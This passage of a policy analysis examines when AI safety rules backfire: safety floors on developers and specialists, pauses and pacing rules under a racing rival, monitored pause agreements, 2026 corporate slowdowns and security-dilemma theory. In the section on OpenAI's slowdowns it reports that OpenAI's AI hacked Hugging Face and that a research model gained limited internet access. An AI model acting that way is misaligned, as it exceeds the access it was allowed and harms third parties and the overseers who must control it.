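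A floor of 1 on the finished product stops the specialist from breaking its promise. Regulation here is a commitment device, removing a tempting option so that others can rely on a promise. The floor on the developer protects the specialist, because without it the developer would invest only 0.29 and the specialist would earn nothing. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

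The firms' gains end when the floors reach 0.75 and 1.5, where each firm again earns 0.1875, the same as with no rules. Higher floors make products safer but leave the firms earning less than they would with no rules, and at 1 and 2 the firms only break even.

The economics of accident law leads to similar advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them encourages that party to invest too little in reducing it. It adds that the provider of a defective AI model is hard to hold liable under product-liability law. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for both providers of general-purpose models and companies that build applications on them.

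### The general result

The backfire doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. In the safety-only game, suppose the developer's cost is *c*₀ times the square of its contribution, and the specialist's cost is *c*₁ times the square of its contribution. Revenue is *r* times final safety, and the developer receives a share *δ* of it. Without rules, final safety is *δr*/(2*c*₀) + (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁). Laufer and colleagues prove that for any positive costs and revenue, and any split that gives both firms some of the revenue, there is a floor below this level that backfires if it applies only to the specialist.

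If the safety floor is just below the unregulated level and the developer cuts its contribution a little, the specialist has to make up almost all of the cut. The developer saves money on safety and loses hardly any revenue.

In the PNAS version, products have a second feature, performance, which also brings in revenue. The theorem then also requires that safety work not make performance work so much more expensive, or the reverse, that a firm would choose only one of them. Suppose a firm pays *s*² + *t*² + 2*kst* to add safety *s* and performance *t*, and customers value both equally. The condition is then that *k* is below 1 for both firms, which includes cases where work on one feature lowers the cost of the other or doesn't affect it. If the firms would invest nothing in safety without a rule, no floor can backfire, because safety is already at zero.

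Laufer and colleagues also prove that safety floors slightly above what both firms would otherwise choose make the product safer and raise both firms' profits. This result requires a stricter condition, which also limits how much work on one feature can reduce the cost of the other. If that reduction is very large, the market may already give the firms enough reason to invest in both.

The PNAS version leaves out the safety-only game and is more cautious than the preprint. It stresses that the theorems prove only that harmful floors exist, and that the range of such floors can be narrow. Its statement of the backfire theorem seems to contain a slip, because it places the harmful floor just below the developer's own unregulated contribution (0.25 in the example), where a floor has no effect. The full proof in Laufer and colleagues' June 2025 revision uses a floor just below the final safety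 level, which agrees with the example.

### What the result depends on

The model assumes that customers pay for safety, which requires them to recognise it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) points out that buyers struggle to judge the quality of AI products. It cites DoNotPay, a company that falsely claimed its "robot lawyer" could replace human legal expertise.

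When customers pay less for safety, a narrower range of floors backfires. If each unit of safety brought in 0.2 instead of 1, the firms would reach a safety level of only 0.10 without a rule, and only floors between 0.075 and 0.10 would backfire. Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers from a catastrophe, so a floor high enough to prevent one would probably be far above the level the market provides, and such a floor can't backfire in this model.

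In the model, safety added by the specialist is also a perfect substitute for safety added by the developer. Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model. A specialist might then be unable to make up for a developer's cuts to safety at a reasonable cost. The developer could leave less of that work to others, but any cuts it did make would be more dangerous.

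The model also makes the strong assumption that the specialist complies with the rule. If the developer has invested nothing, the specialist would earn 0.0625 by ignoring the floor of 0.49 and adding only 0.25. It complies only if the expected penalty is more than 0.0576. If the developer invested nothing because it expected enforcement that never came, final safety would fall to 0.25, half the level without a rule. The rule can also backfire when both firms know that enforcement is weak. If the expected penalty were only 0.02, the developer would invest about 0.10 to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist, and final safety would still be 0.49.

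The example has only one developer and one specialist. If there were several developers, a specialist could avoid one that had cut its safety work. In the example, the specialist would earn 0.1875 with a developer that still invested 0.25, but only 0.0049 with one that invested nothing. Laufer and colleagues agree that competition between developers could plausibly reduce the problem, but they leave the question to future work.

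Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, keeps a single provider but adds competition among the firms that buy its model, such as travel agencies that use the same model to run their chatbots. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money, and more safety training makes accidents less likely. In this model, minimum standards for the provider or the firms increase investment in safety, and weak standards don't backfire. Strict standards reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

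Tsoy thinks Laufer and colleagues got a different result because they used a simpler cost function and didn't model competition and bargaining directly. The timing of negotiations may matter too. Laufer and colleagues' firms agree on the split before the developer invests, so a developer that cuts its safety work keeps its full share. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing and can expect a lower fee for a less safe model. Real contracts don't quite match either arrangement. According to Qian and colleagues, providers usually charge customers by how much data they use for training and how much they then use the model. A provider paid this way gains from safety only if safer products attract more use. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether weak rules against them would backfire.

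Neither model uses data from real AI companies, and the comparisons Laufer and colleagues draw with other industries are loose. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe avoided liability because it didn't. Congress then passed Section 230, which shields such services, partly because it worried that the rulings would discourage moderation. But those courts penalised the safety effort itself, while the developer in the model cuts its effort because someone else has to make up for it.

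Amazon's use of delivery contractors is a closer parallel. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving contractors working under pressure from Amazon's policies, and Amazon argues that the contractors are responsible. But to show a backfire, Laufer and colleagues would need evidence that Amazon would have done more for safety if the contractors had had no legal duties, and they give none.

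## Models of pauses and pacing rules when a rival keeps going

A pause is a temporary halt to the training of more capable AI. A pacing rule slows that training without stopping it. Either is coercive if a government enforces it, but a government can enforce it only on developers within its reach. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing everyone at once, though one warned that a bad version could make things worse.

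### Why a pause might backfire

Campaigners want a pause that would bind every country, cover chips as well as software, and end gradually. Opponents usually expect that any pause governments adopted would bind only a few Western countries, leave chip-making alone, and end in a rush once other countries caught up.

Even some people who would welcome a global pause fear that campaigning for one might produce only a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that left everyone free to improve chips, algorithms and existing models. When the ban ended, or developers found a way round it, progress might be faster than it would have been without the ban, and the international race more intense.

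They are open to some partial pauses. A US law that capped training runs at their present size, with broad public support, might do good even if enforcement was weak and no other country joined, because it would show the world how seriously Americans took the danger. They think an executive order that the next president would probably cancel would be worse. They have little confidence in either opinion.

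### Rivals catch up

The simplest objection to a pause is that if the United States stopped and China didn't, China would close the gap. Opponents add that other governments would invest more while they had a chance to get ahead, and that their progress would limit how long the pause could last.

A leader can pause for some time without being overtaken, possibly for longer than its lead suggests, because a country six months behind may depend heavily on copying the leader and would have no new work to copy. The prediction that rivals would invest more during a pause is a guess about how governments would react. They might instead take the pause as evidence that the danger is real.

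The leader could also use the time to negotiate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research paused as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

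### Research moves out of reach

A pause can also cause leakage. Opponents expect illegal labs to train models remotely on foreign hardware, and legal labs to design models that fall just outside the definition of a banned system. They also expect the least cautious researchers to move abroad first. If so, the training runs that continued would be more dangerous on average than the ones that stopped.

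*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post by a contributor to Anima Labs, argues that a huge amount of untracked computing power already exists and that the threat of regulation would scatter it across grey and black markets. The contributor doubts that a ban on training new models could hold for more than three or four years.

The usual reply is that the largest training runs need data centres that inspectors can find, so a hidden lab would have few chips and make slow progress. This is less reassuring for a long pause than for a short one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a lab with four times the research compute (computing power) progresses only twice as fast. By the same rule, a hidden lab with equally good models and 1 per cent of the leader's research compute would progress a tenth as fast as the leader did before the pause. It would make little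 more than a month's progress in a one-year pause, but at least a year's in a ten-year pause.

Long pauses are also harder to enforce because computation keeps getting cheaper, as Barnett (2023) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Its price has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban on chip-making raised costs by 1,000 per cent, further progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms, which researchers can find with little equipment, would cancel it sooner.

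### Unused chips and a sudden jump

Developers who stop training larger models while chip factories keep running build up a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that they could use for training but don't. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given budget could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause, and unused ideas would have accumulated too.

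If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could jump straight to far more powerful models. Opponents consider such jumps the main source of danger, because people learn to control AI by finding and fixing faults in slightly weaker systems, which a jump would skip.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. After one year, the same money would buy only about a third more computing. But companies also keep buying chips, and Gan assumes that a lab's total compute doubles every six months, so it would quadruple in a year.

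A lab can use the extra chips for safety research instead of a jump in capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a lab that normally spends half its compute on making AI more capable. If it starts a year late with four times the compute, it can follow its original schedule with only an eighth of the total. The rest of that half, three eighths of the total, can go to safety research. The overhang then makes development safer, but only if somebody stops the lab from using the spare chips to go faster, so a regulator would need to keep a limit on research compute after the pause ended. Opponents doubt that politicians would manage such a careful exit.

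### A pause that doesn't end

Barnett mainly worries that a pause would last too long. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe, so if a law required proof, governments would tend to extend the pause. The overhang would add to the pressure to extend it, because a restart would look more frightening the longer the pause lasted.

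Keeping such a pause in force for decades would be very hard. Barnett compares the problem to eliminating tax havens, which survive because any country that offers low taxes attracts money from the rest. A country that broke a global ban on AI could gain far more. Barnett thinks that only worldwide surveillance and policing could prevent such violations, and that the political damage from these measures might outlast the pause.

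This argument concerns the downsides of a pause that works. It is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a sudden jump when a pause ends, since a permanent pause would never lead to one. A fixed restart date would partly address the concern, although Barnett points out that Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was meant to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out.

### A leader, a follower and two kinds of danger

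*Agreements Have a Clock* quantifies the risk that a rival catches up. Gan uses the same race as the model of three competing labs, so at full speed the leader takes 18 months and faces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan chose many of the other figures, so the results illustrate how the mechanisms fit together and are not forecasts.

Progress speeds up sharply towards the end, because the lab has more chips and because better models do research faster. The leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the distance and 3 months for the second half, which also carries three quarters of the danger.

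Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a powerful model in use and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties and builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the usual 5 per cent of compute lowers the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent.

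A lab that goes slowly therefore takes each step with more safety knowledge, but it spends more months exposed to state hazard. During a full pause, step hazard stops, and state hazard continues but shrinks as safety research advances.

The follower starts six months behind and always goes at full speed. It advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has done (diffusion). Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. The follower does safety research too, but learns only half as fast.

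A simplified version, in which the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, shows why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than six months. Suppose the follower starts 100 points behind and gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 by copying the leader (diffusion) and 3.4 by its own research. At that rate it would catch up in six months. But once the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. It gains only 10 points a month when it is 50 points behind and only 3.4 near the end, so catching up takes 12 months.

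### How a safety rule can raise the global risk

Gan first looks at the leading lab alone. A monthly risk ceiling, which slows the lab just enough to keep its hazard below a limit, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. A research-model lag, which makes the lab do its research with models that are some months old, cuts it to 68 per cent.

When the follower races, the same two rules backfire. If neither country has a rule, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A ceiling on the leader raises it to 97 per cent, and a lag raises it to 87 per cent. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in per cent. The middle columns split the first figure by which country causes the catastrophe, and don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

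| Rule for the leader | Global chance if the first arrival ends all danger | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Global chance if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |
| Research-model lag | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| 12-month pause, all chips serve customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
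| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |

The ceiling fails because it slows the leader near the finish, where hazard is highest. By then the follower also has powerful models, but less safety knowledge to control them. Slowing the leader at this stage therefore exposes the world for longer to both programmes at their most dangerous. The research-model lag also causes most of its delay late in the race.

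A pause does the least harm early, while the follower's models are still below the level Gan counts as dangerous. The leader then completes the final stage of development quickly, with an extra year of safety knowledge. But a 12-month pause also uses up the leader's entire lead, so the leader would have no time to respond if anything went wrong.

How the lab uses its chips during the pause matters just as much. If all the chips serve customers and safety research stops, the chance of catastrophe is 71 per cent instead of 29, and the follower overtakes. A rule that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, without slowing development, results in a lower chance of catastrophe than that, 57 per cent.

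The follower doesn't respond to the rule in any of these cases. It even advances a little more slowly when the leader slows down, because there is less to copy. The extra danger comes from a careless programme that was already running. So the model shows that a rule on one country can increase global danger, but not that it provokes a rival into racing harder.

A rule designed for domestic competition can go wrong in the same way. In Gan's model of three labs, the best common speed limit cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. That limit allows only 0.06 per cent of compute for capability research, so a leader with a foreign follower would lose its lead after about 14 months. To stay ahead to the finish, the leader must devote at least 0.85 per cent of compute to capability research, which gives a global risk of 72 per cent if safety research stays at its usual level. The best constant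 share is 2.5 per cent, which gives a risk of 57 per cent.

### What the reversal depends on

In the main version, all danger ends when the first country reaches the finish. Gan suggests that the winner might, for example, use its AI to protect everyone from the follower's AI. Under this assumption, a fast leader ends the danger sooner, and any delay near the finish prolongs it.

If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the backfire disappears. The chance of catastrophe is about 99 per cent with or without the ceiling, and the lag lowers it slightly, to 97 per cent. An early pause also loses most of its benefit, leaving the chance at 94 per cent. Both the warning about ceilings and the good result for the pause therefore depend on the assumption that the winner could make a rival's AI safe.

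In that version, the follower's own caution matters most. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause by the leader would be 62 per cent instead of 94. If the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would be 47 per cent, so a leader that slows down has good reason to publish what it learns about safety.

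Gan also assumes that a month of safety research produces as much knowledge on early models as on later ones. Opponents of a pause deny this, arguing that research on aligning AI (making it pursue the goals its developers intend) achieved little before 2020, when nobody had a general-purpose model to study, and that it would stall again if researchers couldn't work with stronger models. If they are right, an early pause would add much less safety than the 29 per cent suggests and pausing later would be better, although a late pause also leaves the world most exposed to the follower.

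*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much depends on this unknown. Gan replaces the rival with a deadline that allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator also promises a ceiling on monthly hazard, close to the 1 per cent that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months that the deadline allows for all the work.

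If safety research were less than about 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, those 17.2 months would become more than 30, and no rule would let the regulator keep both promises. A regulator that set only a ceiling on danger would have to let the delay grow while the rival advanced. A rule that fixes how the lab divides its compute avoids this growing delay because the dates are known in advance, but the level of danger then depends on how well the safety research goes.

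A lab can nearly achieve the best possible result by spending the allowed delay entirely on safety research, then following its original development schedule with a small share of its larger stock of chips. If safety research is just productive enough for the lab to keep both promises this way, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers lose all of the value of the lab's services in the first two years, and 13 per cent of the value over five years.

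### An agreement to pause together

If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, neither gains on the other. A 12-month joint pause gives a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than 12 months, while a joint pause can continue. The chance of catastrophe falls to 7 per cent with a 24-month joint pause and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month one. These results also assume that no danger remains after the first arrival. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent instead of 7.

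A pause is hard to sustain because each country can gain by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, both countries race.

With monitoring, a country that detects its rival's cheating before the rival catches up can restart its own programme, and both then get 1.0. If the chance of detection in time is 32 per cent, a country that cheats can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by keeping the agreement. The chance therefore has to be at least 32 per cent to remove the incentive to cheat.

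Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. In the example, this allows enough inspection to detect cheating after 18 months on average, which gives a 32 per cent chance of detecting it within 6.89 months. The agreement can therefore last only while the leader's response window, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up, is at least 6.89 months.

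The window shrinks even if everyone obeys the pause, because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. The compute overhang therefore matters during the pause too. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after a year needs 8.61 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.74. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

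If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could afford twice as much of it, and a window of 3.45 months would be enough. Cooperation would then last through month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies, but the agreement doesn't fail, because a follower that began to cheat couldn't catch up before the pause's scheduled end at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the required window would be 13.79 months and the agreement could never start.

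| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with inspection | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

Agreement is harder when rivals are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost, but one could start if that cost were halved.

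These dates are also illustrative, since Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Even when the agreement works, cheating would succeed about two times in three, but it would not be worth the risk. Overtaking a paused leader is also assumed to be decisive in the game. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would pull ahead, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have much less reason to cheat.

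Greater fear of a race doesn't always make cooperation easier. If governments believed that a race carried the 80 per cent risk assumed in the scenario, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting rather than restart. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. Cooperation would therefore be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

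Gan designed the game as a test for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal of July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. That five-year pause is far longer than any period in the table. But the window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep it from shrinking. That would be politically harder, because chips have many other uses.

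### Voluntary slowdowns in 2026

Two leading American AI companies slowed down in 2026 without being legally required to. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a sequel to a September essay that had called for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

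In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Lifland's post, the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. These judgments are compatible, because a company that pauses for six weeks may lose much of its lead, but the pause changes little for the world if that company's other research and all its rivals continue.

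Better security may matter more than the lost weeks. In Gan's model, keeping the leader's methods secret is represented by halving diffusion, which lengthens the longest safe pause from 12 to 15.2 months. The chance of catastrophe after the 15.2-month pause is 18 per cent, compared with 29 per cent.

Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposes for the whole industry, delayed it by 126 days. The delays are short because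 researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

This two-week wait is a short version of the research-model lag that backfired in Gan's scenario. The AI Futures Project's example of a lag is nine months, so the result for a long lag near the end of a race is weak evidence about such a short wait.

Amodei wants laws as well as promises. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposed principles, which include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement. On the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing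 each limit.

OpenAI's slowdowns followed safety problems. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* recounts that after OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that the company had paused training of the models involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

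These cases show that companies in a close race will sometimes stop for days or weeks. They are weak evidence about whether a compulsory pause would backfire, because the companies chose the timing and could resume when they liked, and nobody knows how fast their rivals would have gone if there had been no pause.

### The White House accord and the fear of China

September's White House accord commits its signatories to less than either company's slowdown, since it sets no limit on speed. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According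 to its text, these steps might later become law.

The administration has openly preferred this approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In the same week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November, *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

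Gan's scenario partly supports that concern, since a leader that slows too much on its own loses its lead, and one that slows at the wrong time can make the world less safe. But the concern doesn't apply to every rule. In the model, the leader keeps its full lead if it has to do more safety research at the expense of serving customers, and it stays ahead after an early pause of less than 12 months. A pause of two or three years would need China's cooperation.

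## Models of threats and technology denial between states

In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the follower raced at full speed whatever the leader did. A real government may start to race because it feels threatened by a rival's policy. Political scientists studied this kind of reaction long before it became a concern in AI policy.

### How one state's safety alarms another

Many of the things states do for their own safety make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. A householder, by contrast, can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could protect its shipping, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack. Jervis considers the British half right about the German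 fleet, but adds that they often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

Leaders who don't understand the dilemma misread other states' protests as signs of aggression. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and a senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary. On that view, only a state that plans to attack would object. An American official who thought chip controls were purely defensive could likewise take Chinese complaints as evidence of aggressive plans.

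Jervis also argues that pressure on a rival is likely to fail unless it makes a breakdown in cooperation the rival's worst possible outcome. Otherwise the rival can refuse to cooperate, and in the long run it will probably decide that the state threatening it is aggressive. Suppose a country values a race between both sides at 2 and being the only careful side at 1. Export controls that lower the value of the race to 1.5 hurt the country, but it still does better by racing than by giving in.

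A state can instead make cooperation safer for its rival. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since it would then have less to fear. But a less vulnerable rival is also harder to coerce.

### When threats deter and when they provoke

Two models of how wars start have opposite implications for the use of threats. In the deterrence model, an ambitious state takes concessions as a sign of weakness and demands more. It may then ignore a final warning that is genuine, so firmness from the start is safer. In the spiral model, a state punishes a rival that is mainly afraid. The rival becomes more hostile, the punisher decides that it was too lenient, and the conflict grows, so conciliation is safer. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that the security dilemma gives the spiral a rational foundation, so it can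 develop without foolish leaders.

Which model applies depends above all on what the rival wants. Jervis concluded that the two camps in the Cold War debate disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions, not about international relations in general. Misjudging a rival's intentions in either direction can be disastrous. Britain treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, a policy that would have suited an insecure Germany but helped bring about a war that devastated Europe.

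MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's work, adds several conditions that affect how risky threats and concessions are. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions are riskier if the rival is strong, because it will probably assume it won them by making threats. They are also riskier if the rival can use what it gains to take more.

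Advanced chips fit that last description, since a country can use them to develop military AI and to design better chips. That is a good reason to deny them to a state bent on domination. But if China mainly fears being dominated, denial would confirm the fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Their evidence is China's public statements and actions, which can't rule out a secret programme.

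Technology matters as well as intentions. Jervis describes four possible worlds, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a state can tell its rival's offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states have reason to strike first | States alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe |
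| Offence and defence look different | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but aggression may succeed | Safest: aggressors reveal themselves and have little chance |

Beliefs about technology can matter more than the technology itself. In 1914, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence, but Europe's leaders thought that whoever moved first would win quickly. Jervis thinks they would have behaved very differently had they known.

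The same data centre can train a medical model or plan a cyberattack, so AI would belong in the most dangerous world if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Whether it could is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead.

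Chip controls are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis quotes a Spanish diplomat who said a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Washington can describe the controls as keeping AI out of Chinese weapons, while Beijing sees an attempt to hold back its whole economy. Safety research is less ambiguous, and Rendall and colleagues think joint work on it might succeed even if other agreements fail.

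A peaceful state may still struggle to prove its intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive weapons, so adopting them reveals little about a state's motives. A peaceful state must then make large concessions to show it is peaceful. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

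### Acting before a rival gets stronger

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a deal depends on a promise that one side will later be able to break.

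Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 this year and 90 afterwards, and a war would reduce each state's payoff by 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. Next year its chance will be only 20 per cent.

If the declining state doesn't attack, the rising state can give it all of this year's 10. Next year the rising state could expect 72 − 10 = 62 from a war over the remaining 90, so it won't accept less. The declining state would then get at most 10 + 28 = 38, which is less than it expects from war now, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state 55, because the rising state would keep 45 instead of the 30 it expects from war. The rising state would promise this, but nobody could force it to keep the promise once it was stronger.

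Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can produce both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

A leading state that fears being overtaken can deny its rival technology, such as chips, instead of going to war. If this slows the shift in power, it weakens the case for more drastic action. In the example, if the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, it could get up to 65 by keeping the peace and would have no reason to attack.

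But denial can create the same problem for its target. A country that expected to catch up may now expect to fall permanently behind, and the leader can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage. The target then has a reason to act while it still can, by stockpiling chips, stealing model weights or, at the extreme, attacking. In standard models, rising states avoid war because peace lets them grow stronger (Monteiro and Debs, 2018, *An Economic Theory of War*). Successful denial would remove that reason to wait. So the more effectively controls hold a rival back, the more likely they are to provoke it.

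Opinions differ on how likely this is to end in war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory, argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before any state develops superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

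### Why a bigger disaster may not slow a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that states won't slow down even if an AI disaster would ruin them all.

In Tan's model, two states can deploy AGI, an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Its value is *V*, and the chance that it is safe is *π*. If it isn't safe, each state loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The first to deploy pays a cost, *I*, and the other gets a share, *S*, of the value. The expected payoffs are:

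- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and deploying it costs 8. Leading is better than following when *V* is above 10. But if *D* is 100, the leader expects a net gain only when *V* is above 35. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states in it rush to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. When *V* is 30, for example, the leader expects a payoff of −4 and the follower −20.

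If the disaster is twice as bad, those payoffs become −24 and −40. Leading is still better by 16, and the suicide region now extends from 10 to 60. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait for a value of 60 with the smaller disaster and 110 with the larger one.

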